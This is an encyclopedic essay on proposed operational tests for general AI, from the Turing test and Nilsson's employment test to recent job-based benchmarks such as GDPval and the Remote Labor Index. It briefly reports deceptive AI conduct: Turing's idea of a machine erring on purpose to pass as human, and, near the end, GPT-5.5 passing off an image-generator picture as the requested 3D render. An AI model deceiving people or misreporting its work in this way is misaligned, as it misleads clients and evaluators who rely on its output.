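# Operational tests proposed for artificial general intelligence

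## What an operational test of general intelligence is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can, including tasks it was not built for. Researchers have long disagreed about how to recognise one. Some try to define intelligence and then look for it. Others skip the definition and name something the machine must do, such as hold a conversation, do a job or earn a degree. An operational test is a procedure, with a stated task, setting and pass condition, proposed for deciding whether a system is an AGI.

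Narrow AI is a system built or tuned for one kind of task that cannot take up another without re-engineering. A chess program may beat the world champion and still be unable to play draughts. Generality is the breadth of tasks and settings that a single system can handle, including unfamiliar ones. A new employee shows it when she works out whom to ask about expenses and learns software she has never seen. An AGI would have that sort of range. Its owner could give it a tax return and then a broken irrigation schedule without needing its developers to modify it. Human-level AI is an older name for much the same idea. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, used it for a machine that can do what people can do, such as the work they do for a living.

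### Why many skills need not add up to generality

Collecting many skills may not make a machine general. In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, imagined a "Kludge AI" that joins the best narrow programs of the day into one system. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most.

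This describes most people too, since a good cardiologist is usually a poor welder. Statistics would not distinguish people from a Kludge AI either. Psychologists infer a general factor in human intelligence partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Muehlhauser points out that a Kludge AI with more hardware would also improve at many things at once. But it would lack the capacity to solve "somewhat-arbitrary problems in somewhat-arbitrary environments" and to carry learning from one domain into another. The cardiologist can learn to weld by taking a course, while the Kludge AI would need its engineers to add a welding module.

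A system can get the same test score whether it has general intelligence or a separate program for each task. If an examiner publishes a list of fifty tasks, engineers can write fifty programs and a selector to choose among them, which critics call a "big switch". A test of generality therefore needs to include something the builders did not prepare for, or its proposer must give a reason to think that preparing for everything in it would be as hard as building a general intelligence.

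### The parts of a test

An ordinary driving test has all the important parts of an operational test. The task is to drive a car along a route. The setting is a public road with other traffic. The standard of success is a maximum number of faults. The help allowed includes road signs but not advice from the examiner. The claim that a pass supports is that this person can drive alone, at night, in a town he has never visited, which goes far beyond what the examiner saw.

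Predicting a lifetime of driving from a forty-minute test is fairly safe with people, since examiners know a good deal about what else a person who passes can do. The same inference is much less safe with machines. Muehlhauser admits that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have thought a self-driving car meant that AGI had arrived. But Google's engineers built theirs with what the MIRI essay calls "cheats", including a precise map, made in advance, of almost every road and parking lot in the country. Hardly anyone in the 1960s would have thought to forbid that kind of help.

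Claims about what a test shows also differ in strength. A test is sufficient if only a general intelligence could pass it, and necessary if every general intelligence would pass it. Passing a sufficient test therefore shows that a machine is general, and failing a necessary one shows that it is not. Learning a new card game from a spoken explanation is plausibly a necessary test. A machine that cannot do it is hardly general, but one that can may be good only at card games. Many achievements are neither sufficient nor necessary and are at most signs of progress.

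Experts have confused skill at a particular task with general intelligence before. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", though they cautioned that some trick might do the job, as the wheel does the job of the leg. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Machines overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, but this mainly showed progress in chess.

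### The Turing test

Later proposers had the Turing test in mind, usually as something to replace. It began as a parlour game. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the game. An interrogator sends questions by teleprinter to a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to prevent one. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. In the standard version today, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine, both of which claim to be human, and the machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person.

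Turing chose typed answers to separate intellectual from physical capacities. He saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, and he ruled that the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". The game is broad because the interrogator can raise any subject. Turing's specimen questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The witness takes half a minute to answer the sum and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

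Turing offered the game as a sufficient test but not a necessary one. A machine might think, yet lose because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives the reasoning behind the claim that the test is sufficient. People's conversation is enough evidence that they are intelligent, so a machine whose conversation nobody can tell from theirs should also be judged intelligent.

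The pass mark has caused some confusion. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular individuals, points out that this was a forecast, not part of the criterion. In 2014 the organiser of one contest nevertheless announced that a chatbot had passed after it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 33% of the judges.

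Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had by then funded an annual contest for over twenty years. At the first Loebner Prize, in Boston in November 1991, ten judges recruited through a newspaper advertisement typed to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. The organisers knew that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so they limited each one to a single topic and forbade the judges "trickery or guile". Five of the ten judges ranked the winning program as human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so even nonsensical replies fit the topic. Three judges mistook a woman who knew a lot about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much. Shieber, who served as a referee, concluded that the contest rewarded "cheap tricks".

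The larger prizes had stricter conditions. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a silver medal and $25,000 would go to a program that fooled half the judges in text, and a gold medal and $100,000 to one that could also respond verbally and visually. In *Re: Turing Test question*, an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Loebner (2001) said he thought Turing had intended a more general test than people recognised. Loebner had wanted to require robotics as well, but lost the argument with his own committee. Programs were still far from meeting these conditions in 2011. The organisers' page for that year's contest, the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011), lists qualifying questions such as whether an ant is larger than an anteater, and records that the finalists fooled none of the judges. A junior panel of schoolchildren, with ten minutes for each program,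 also identified the machine every time.

### Machines that pass

Results changed with large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report experiments that they first released in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as interrogator and as human witness. The interrogator had five minutes to question a person and a machine on a split screen before naming the human. They analyzed 1,023 of these games. A later replication of 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes, used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which had gone out of service.

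| Machine witness | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | – |

Interrogators who guessed would mistake the machine for the human half the time. They did better than that against ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included as a check that they were not simply guessing. Against GPT-4.5 with a persona, they mistook the machine for the human nearly three times in four. In earlier three-party tests with older models, interrogators had identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

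The persona was a written instruction to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the models were still told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator, but they clearly failed with the undergraduates. Whether a model passes therefore depends on how much help the test allows. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the same behaviour into the models. That is fair, but Bergen concedes in the UC San Diego news release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out on their own what appearing human would take.

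In a later experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona and then ran the three-party game in Finnish with no time limit. They expected the model to fail, since Finnish is scarce in training data and the spoken language differs considerably from the written one. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Colloquial Finnish often misled the judges, who treated it as a sign of a human in 23 interim assessments and were right in only 2 of them. Thirty-six judges are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but the model evidently did not need a researcher to write its persona.

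Speech was harder to fake. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that speak, and human judges correctly classified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine.

### What a pass is worth

Jones and Bergen do not think the text results settle whether machines are intelligent, which implies that the Turing test is not sufficient in practice. They suggest that it measures humanlikeness, and their records of interrogators' behavior support this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most reliable ways they identified the human was by noticing that a witness did not know something.

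This weakens the argument for sufficiency, because Shieber's reasoning depends on a judge who questions the machine across the range of human abilities and finds no difference. Turing's rules permit such questioning but don't require it, and a chat about somebody's weekend leaves most of a machine's abilities untested. Jones and Bergen mention tougher versions, with expert judges, games lasting hours and rewards for correct verdicts. A pass under those conditions would be much better evidence of generality.

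Tougher judges would not resolve the other two complaints. One is that the game rewards deception. The philosopher Ned Block objected decades ago that it rests solely on the ability to fool people, and Jones, in the UC San Diego release, calls it "a game about lying for the models". An honest machine would lose even if it knew more than any human. The other complaint is that the game tests only conversation. The interrogator may not demand demonstrations, so a witness who can talk convincingly about mending a boiler does as well as one who can mend it. Nilsson's answer, in 2005, was to leave out the conversation and test whether machines could do the jobs that people do.

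## Nilsson's employment test: can machines do the jobs people do?

Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, asked whether machines able to reason, judge and perceive would put people out of work. In 2005, in the *AI Magazine* article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he made employment the basis of a test for whether a machine had reached human level. Criticism of the Turing test was common by then. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005), in the same issue, mentions critics who found the test too concerned with language and too detached from the physical world.

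Nilsson sets out his "employment test" in a passage reprinted by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Until then, Nilsson would measure progress by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". The word "acceptably" suggests an employer's standard, so a machine working as a paralegal would only have to be good enough for a law firm to keep it on. The article's summary refers to "most" of the tasks that people do for pay, but the test itself refers only to "the jobs", so it is unclear whether a machine that could do 80% of them would pass.

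Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, calls this the pragmatic approach to general intelligence. It treats people as the example that matters and compares machines with them. Turing's game does that too, but Nilsson had no interest in whether a machine could fool anyone, and a machine can pass his employment test without deception.

Nilsson illustrated the range of work with 22 job titles from America's Job Bank. The full list had more than 1,500, according to his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), which show the same sample. Eight of the 22 are mainly manual: maid and housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, engine assembler and hand packer. The other 14 are meeting planner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, library assistant, procurement and sales engineer,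 paralegal, lodging manager, proofreader, tour guide, geographer, security guard, retail salesperson, and marriage and family counselor.

Unlike Turing's game, Nilsson's test includes physical work. A program without a robot could do at most 14 of the 22 jobs on his list, or 64%, and the true maximum is lower because security guards patrol and tour guides walk. The cleaner's job alone covers the coffee test, which the Foresight Institute treats as a special case of Nilsson's test. In a history of the field, Nilsson (2010) describes AI's goal as machines that can do most of what people do, specifically the things "thought to require 'intelligence'". Few people would include the test's dishwashing among those, but researchers have often misjudged which work is easy. In 1973 a panel of AI experts expected a prototype robot servant, capable of every household task, by 2000. When Nilsson wrote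 his history, such a robot still seemed to him a long way off.

Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, as it stood in 2022, described a much easier test than Nilsson's, requiring a machine to perform "an economically important job" at least as well as people in the same job. A program that could only proofread could pass that version, but it would succeed at only one of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample.

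### From jobs automated to jobs that could be automated

As MIRI notes, Nilsson decided to "finesse" whether a job had actually been automated and to ask only whether "we have the capability to automate" it. Earlier in the same article, he had considered looking at which jobs machines now do. He changed his mind partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

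A simple count of lost jobs would be a misleading test of machine intelligence, because jobs can disappear without intelligent machines taking them over. Makers of buggy whips, which drivers of horse-drawn carriages used, lost their trade because people bought cars. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, observes that the mass-produced car drastically cut demand for many occupations connected with horses. He also reports that farming employed 41% of the American workforce in 1900 and 2% in 2000, mostly because of machinery and other new technology. Tractors contributed to this decline, although they are not intelligent.

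The count can also understate what machines can do, because people may keep doing jobs that machines could do. José Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, distinguishes what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do. He writes that it may one day be possible to automate most of a physician's tasks, but that ethical objections or social pressure may prevent this from ever happening. A hotel will also keep its human dishwasher if a robot costs more. Under Nilsson's revised wording, the machine still gets credit for these jobs.

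Capability, however, is harder to observe than employment. Someone has to demonstrate or estimate it, and estimates can be badly off. Bessen (2020) describes how the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne had a panel of machine-learning experts decide which of some 70 occupations were "fully automatable" in 2013. The panel decided that, given sufficient data, these included accountant, loan officer and judicial law clerk. Nobody had fully automated those jobs by the time Bessen wrote. By Nilsson's own distinction, this does not prove the panel wrong, since a job may survive for reasons other than a machine's inability to do it. But the panel judged occupations without watching a machine do the work. To count as a test, Nilsson's proposal needs a trial in which the machine does the job.

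The test also needs to specify whether a machine faces the jobs of 2005 or those of the year in which it takes the test. In a later essay, *The Future of Work*, Nilsson expects automation to create new jobs and thinks machines will be able to do many of those too. If the examiners update the list and drop whatever people no longer do for pay, a machine loses credit for the jobs it has taken over. Suppose machines take over 30 jobs out of 100 and people stop doing them. The new list has 70 jobs, none of which a machine can do, so the score falls from 30% to zero. A fixed list avoids this problem, but it gives engineers years to write a program for every job on it.

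### One educable system or thousands of programs

In his summary, Nilsson calls for "general-purpose, educable systems" instead of having engineers work through the list in that way. Such a system could learn or be taught any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. It would start with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, 2011) adopts this summary as a practical goal for the field.

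Nilsson had held this view since at least 1995, when he complained in *Eye on the Prize* that AI had drifted from general problem-solving to "performance programs", each expert in one limited area (Nilsson, 1995). He predicted a new generation of general programs that would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. He recalls in his history that he called such systems "habile", an old word for skilful. An accountant, for example, learns to use a spreadsheet, and learns a different one when the firm changes software. A habile system could likewise take up a tool that its builders had never heard of, whereas the selector in a "big switch" can only choose among the programs its builders supplied.

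An engineering argument also supports this. Building a separate system for each of 1,500 jobs would take 1,500 projects, and engineers would have to revise each system whenever its job changed. Nilsson's lecture slides quote Turing on how the computer had already removed a similar problem. A single universal machine can do the work of any other, so the "office work" of programming it replaces the engineering of a different machine for each job. Nilsson's educable system would then replace much of the programming with teaching.

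Nilsson thought that researchers should teach machines in stages. He cites Turing's suggestion of building a child's mind and educating it, and Marvin Minsky's view that a learning system needs a sequence of gradually harder problems. For the foundation, he points to a list by the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

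None of this is in the wording of the test. Nilsson writes that "AI programs", in the plural, must be able to do the jobs, so a company that had written 1,500 separate programs would satisfy that. He also writes that human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most paid tasks, which makes passing the test necessary for human-level AI but does not show that it is sufficient. In the lecture slides, he lists skills that researchers have programmed separately, such as game playing, speech recognition and expert judgment, and asks, without answering, whether some combination of them would add up to human-level AI.

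I think some of these jobs are too varied for narrow programs. A lodging manager may have to deal with a burst pipe, a drunken guest and a dispute about overtime in one evening, and a program that handled all of that acceptably would already be fairly general. The same applies to a home health aide, but the argument is much weaker for a proofreader or a hand packer, whose work varies less. The big switch would therefore be harder to build than it sounds, but the test as worded still permits it.

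The test can be repaired by requiring that no one has to reprogram the system for new tasks, which Adams and colleagues put first among their requirements for an AGI. The system may still restructure itself to any extent. Their counterexample is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move Watson into healthcare, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it, and people would have had to score the relevant data by hand. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task.

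Nilsson had included a similar rule in an earlier challenge. He recounts that in 1996 he called for a robot that could run errands and do odd jobs in an ordinary office building with no special equipment for robots. It would have to do any task people might reasonably expect of a robot with its sensors and limbs, or learn the task from instruction and training. Its makers could not program it after it left the factory, and it had to work for a year. Nilsson doubted that the makers could foresee everything the occupants would ask for, so the robot would have to learn some of its duties on the job. Applying the same rule to the employment test would exclude the big switch.

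A Stanford project called STAIR was working towards the office challenge when Nilsson wrote his history. Its researchers trained a robot on labelled pictures of mugs, staplers, cereal bowls and other common objects, then tested it on objects it had never seen, including keys, rolls of duct tape and a coil of wire. In 87.8% of attempts, it lifted the object about a foot and held it for 30 seconds. The robot had learned to do this, since nobody had programmed a grip for duct tape, but picking up objects is only one small part of an errand.

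### Too difficult, or the wrong goal?

Nilsson expected some of his colleagues, even those working towards human-level AI, to call the test "far too difficult" because nobody would ever automate all those jobs. In the passage that the Foresight Institute reprints, he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and pointed out that humans do all of those things.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to use the name for something less. The test is still valid even if machines will fail it for a long time, and researchers can report the fraction in the meantime. The test also gave Nilsson a better answer for potential sponsors. When he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, they would ask exactly what the robot was going to do, and "general purpose" seldom satisfied them.

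Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, two AI researchers in Florida, objected to the goal of human-level AI. Nilsson reports their argument that programs already outperform people in many areas, so human level may be too modest an aim. They also argued that AI need not imitate people, just as aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that the world already has plenty of people, so "human cognition is not in short supply". Nilsson answered that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, and that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it.

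The economist Erik Brynjolfsson regards the first of those motives as a danger. Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's claim about paid tasks and warns that machines that replace workers, instead of making them more productive, could concentrate wealth and power. People without power would then have no way to improve their position, a situation he calls the "Turing Trap". This is an argument against trying to pass the test, but it does not make the test a worse measure, because whether a machine can do a paralegal's job does not depend on the consequences.

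### An exam for each job

Nilsson gave no procedure for deciding whether a machine can do a job acceptably. In the MIRI essay, Muehlhauser suggested drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and writing a vocational exam for each, which machines would then take. His model is the American commercial driver's licence, which requires both a written test and a driving test. Of the four definitions of AGI he considers, he leans towards the employment test, which seems to him the hardest.

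Exams would make the test much easier to run, since nobody would have to put a machine to work in a law firm to find out whether it can do a paralegal's job. But Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, warns that existing tests can mislead when given to machines, because their designers wanted to distinguish between people or judge whether a person was fit for something. They had no reason to test what every candidate can do. For example, an examiner of lorry drivers does not check that the candidate can tell a child from a traffic cone, but a machine might fail at that and still do well on the questions about braking distances. Muehlhauser's exams would therefore have to cover many abilities that human exams leave out.

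Some jobs in Nilsson's test have no existing exam to adapt. A restaurant, for example, judges a kitchen worker hired to wash dishes by how he does on a busy night. For such jobs, the test would probably have to be a trial shift.

Muehlhauser worries that the test is a bit "unfair", because he doubts that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. This exposes a gap in Nilsson's reply to his colleagues, since humans collectively do all of those jobs but no individual does them all. The test is fair if "human-level" means the level of humanity as a whole. If it means the level of one person, a machine could be as general as any person alive and still fail, so passing the test would not be necessary for human-level intelligence.

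Muehlhauser replies that many unusually skilled people might pass all or nearly all of the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one. An AGI would have near-perfect memory, think faster and need no sleep, so it could presumably train itself in all the skills much sooner. That may well be true, but the exams would then measure speed and memory as well as generality, and a machine that learned new trades as well as a person but no faster would do badly.

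A fairer version would test for the educable system that Nilsson wanted. After the builders had finished, the examiners would pick a job at random, give the machine the training that a new recruit gets, and then set the exam. A person of ordinary ability could pass this test for many of the jobs on Nilsson's list, though geographers and financial examiners need years of preparation. A collection of ready-made programs would fail whenever the examiners picked a job that its builders had not covered.

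### What counts as a fraction of jobs

Even with perfect exams, the examiners would have to decide how to count the work a machine can do. Suppose an island has 1,000 workers in four occupations. Each occupation consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and a machine can do some of the tasks in each.

| Occupation | Workers | Tasks the machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 50 | 10 of 10 |
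| Ferry booking clerk | 150 | 9 of 10 |
| Cook | 300 | 6 of 10 |
| Carer | 500 | 3 of 10 |

On a strict reading, the machine can do a job only if it can do every task in it. It can do one of the four jobs, the translator's, so it scores 25%. But only 50 of the 1,000 workers are translators, so the score drops to 5% if the examiners weight each job by the number of people who do it.

Now suppose they give credit for each task. The machine can do 28 of the 40 tasks, or 70%. If the tasks are weighted by workers, the machine can do all of the work of 50 translators, 90% of the work of 150 clerks, 60% of the work of 300 cooks and 30% of the work of 500 carers. This equals the work of 50 + 135 + 180 + 150 = 515 of the 1,000 workers, or 51.5%.

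Economists who study automation often use a method between these two, dividing an occupation into tasks and treating the whole occupation as replaceable once computers can do enough of them. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and the choice affects which jobs count. On the island, a threshold of eight tasks in ten would count the booking clerk's job as well as the translator's.

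| Rule | Each job counts equally | Weighted by workers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks required | 25% | 5% |
| Eight of ten tasks required | 50% | 20% |
| Credit for each task | 70% | 51.5% |

The same machine scores anywhere from 5% to 70%, depending on the scoring rule. The rule also affects how large an improvement looks. If the machine learns the booking clerk's last task, the strict score doubles from 25% to 50%, while the task score rises only from 70% to 72.5%. The choice of score could make the same improvement look like a breakthrough or a minor gain.

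Nilsson's phrase, "the fraction of these jobs", suggests counting each occupation equally, as in the left-hand column. This measures generality better, because the 500 carers all do the same kind of work and a machine that learns it has gained one occupation, however many people it could replace. The weighted figures are more useful to a finance minister. However, the equal count depends on how the list divides up the work. If ferry, bus and hotel clerks had been listed separately, a machine that could handle bookings would have scored three times for much the same skill.

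Splitting jobs into tasks makes this worse, because no rule sets how big a task is. Suppose an analyst splits each of the six cooking tasks that the machine can do into two, and leaves the other four cooking tasks whole. The machine can now do 34 of 46 tasks, and its unweighted score rises from 70% to 74% even though its abilities haven't changed. Projects that score machines on real work have to make such choices before they can report a score.

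Some work is missing from the list of tasks. *Digital Labor* criticises Nilsson for counting conspicuous, paid jobs and ignoring unpaid and hidden labour, and argues that every job has subtle parts that go unnoticed. The island's booking clerk, for example, may be the person who notices that an elderly passenger has boarded the wrong ferry. Because that isn't one of her ten listed tasks, a machine could score ten out of ten and still miss the mistake. Hidden labour can also make a machine look more capable than it is. If a booking program quietly passes its difficult calls to a person in another country, the examiners have tested the program and the person together, and Nilsson's wording has no rule about such help.

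## Attempts to score machines on real jobs

Nilsson never measured the fraction of jobs that machines could do, but Sanctuary AI, a robotics company in Vancouver, later attempted something close. In *Building and Testing a General Intelligence Embodied in a Humanoid Robot* (2023), company co-founders Suzanne Gildert and Geordie Rose cite the employment test and start from the premise that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do most economically valuable work. They describe a humanoid robot, its control software and g+, a score they designed to measure human-like intelligence in such robots.

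Gildert and Rose build g+ from descriptions of jobs. This avoids one difficulty with Muehlhauser's vocational exams, because dishwashing has a job description but no exam. But a job description, like any list of tasks, leaves out some of what a worker does.

The company also uses g+ to improve its robots, with an evolutionary algorithm that raises the score in small steps. Engineers need such a score to work towards, but once they have tuned a robot to raise its g+, a high g+ is weaker evidence that the robot is general.

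Sanctuary argues for building a body largely because so many jobs require hands. In a letter to employees published as Sanctuary AI's *The World's Smartest Robot is Living in Vancouver*, Rose wrote that 98.6% of jobs require the dexterity of human hands. This figure describes how people do those jobs, and a machine may not need hands for all of them. A program can produce a paralegal's documents without touching a keyboard, but a machine doing the work of a roofer's helper would still have to handle tools and materials.

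Sanctuary's robots have since done well at a much narrower job. The Robot Report describes a system that feeds a flexible wire into a moving target on a live conveyor, fast enough to keep up with the customer's production line. Ordinary factory automation had struggled with tasks like this. An engine assembler, one of the manual workers on Nilsson's list, has to do many other tasks as well.

### GDPval: experts compare the finished work

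Most later attempts left out robots and tested software on work that people do at a computer. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own work. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks for other laboratories to use.

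Each task comes with finished work by a professional, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. A model does the same task, and experts from that occupation compare the two without knowing which is the model's. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the experts judge the model's work to be as good as the professional's or better.

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best in the first round, with 47.6%. The score reflects how its work compared with that of professionals, not the share of jobs it could do. If two equally good accountants did the same tasks and the judges never declared a tie, each would win about half the time. A score near 50% therefore suggests that the model's work is about as good as a professional's on tasks of this kind. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were approaching industry experts in quality. They also found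 that models did better with more context and more reasoning effort.

Scores soon rose well above that. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. Many of the 2026 results come from a variant, GDPval-AA, that ranks models with Elo ratings, as used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on the second version of this variant, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. Under the Elo formula, a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its comparisons, or about 64% for a 100-point lead. This helps a firm choose between two models, but a rating of 1861 does not by itself show how the model compares with an accountant, which is what Nilsson wanted to know.

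### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

A month after GDPval appeared, a second group published a result far less favorable to AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects. Most of the group worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, or at the data company Scale AI. According to The Decoder, the index has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, or $600 each on average.

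The freelancers came from Upwork. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, gives a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9, with work in 23 fields. One client wants a new 3D model of her engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Another sends a voiceover for a tree-care company and wants a 60-second cartoon advertisement to go with it.

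The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and count the project as automated if a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. The best agent at launch, Manus, met this standard on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%).

The latest scores are much higher. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety) covers models tested up to the summer of 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the November figures, from a comparison that Anthropic published with its newest model, Fable 5.2.

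| Agent or model | Results published | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | Summer 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Summer 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Summer 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

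News reports in July gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score, 16.1%. 新智元 explains that American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The later figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of the full 240 projects.

Better models account for only part of the rise, since the evaluators also improved the conditions. For the summer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, so the first could revise it. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. These conditions seem fair, because a freelancer also has software and time to revise, but they make it harder to tell how much of the progress since October 2025 came from the models.

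### Why the two results differed so much

In late 2025, machines seemed nearly as good as professionals in some studies and almost useless in others, even when the studies tested the same model. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

The Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken a professional and found that the models did no worse on the long ones, which suggests that length does not explain the models' failures. The models could not do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

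The kind of work matters more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio. An agent doing this work has to operate professional software and then look at or listen to the result, and the Center considers this kind of computer use the weakest skill of current agents. Even Fable 5, the best model of the summer, gave the engagement ring crude rounded prongs that no jeweller would accept.

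Human-level work would also score differently on the two benchmarks. On GDPval, a professional as good as the original one would score around 50%, or somewhat more counting ties. On the Remote Labor Index, the original freelancer's work is the standard, so it would score 100%. A second freelancer with the same brief would probably fall short of the first on some projects, so a machine could be as good as a typical freelancer and still score well below 100%.

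All-or-nothing scoring makes the difference larger. Suppose a project has ten parts, the client rejects it if any part is bad, and the machine has the same independent chance of getting each part right. A machine that gets 70% of the parts right will complete 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its projects. If it improves to 91.5%, it will complete 41%. Real projects are less uniform, but a moderate improvement in skill could similarly produce a jump as large as the one from Manus's score to Fable 5.2's.

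Snorkel AI's newer benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, reports both kinds of score for the same work. Its 122 public tasks represent professional work in 55 sub-industries. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the tasks outright but has an overall score of 77.4%. The overall score may matter to an employer who can have someone finish the work, but Nilsson's test requires something closer to the pass rate, because a worker is not doing the job acceptably if someone else always has to fix the output.

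The gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index has narrowed considerably since 2025. GPT-5.2 scored 28 times as high on GDPval as on the index. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index, so even a perfect GDPval score would be less than two and a half times as high. But a client would still reject about 141 of the best model's 240 projects, so the two measures do not yet agree.

### Who judges the work

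Both studies depended on human experts, who are slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. The center adjusted the judge until its verdicts on four earlier models matched the human ones overall, with about 3% of projects accepted. On newer models, the judge accepted more projects than the human evaluators had: 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.33% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

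In one project, for example, a client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator and submitted that as the render. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and compare it with the picture. AI judges are poor at operating such programs for the same reason AI workers are.

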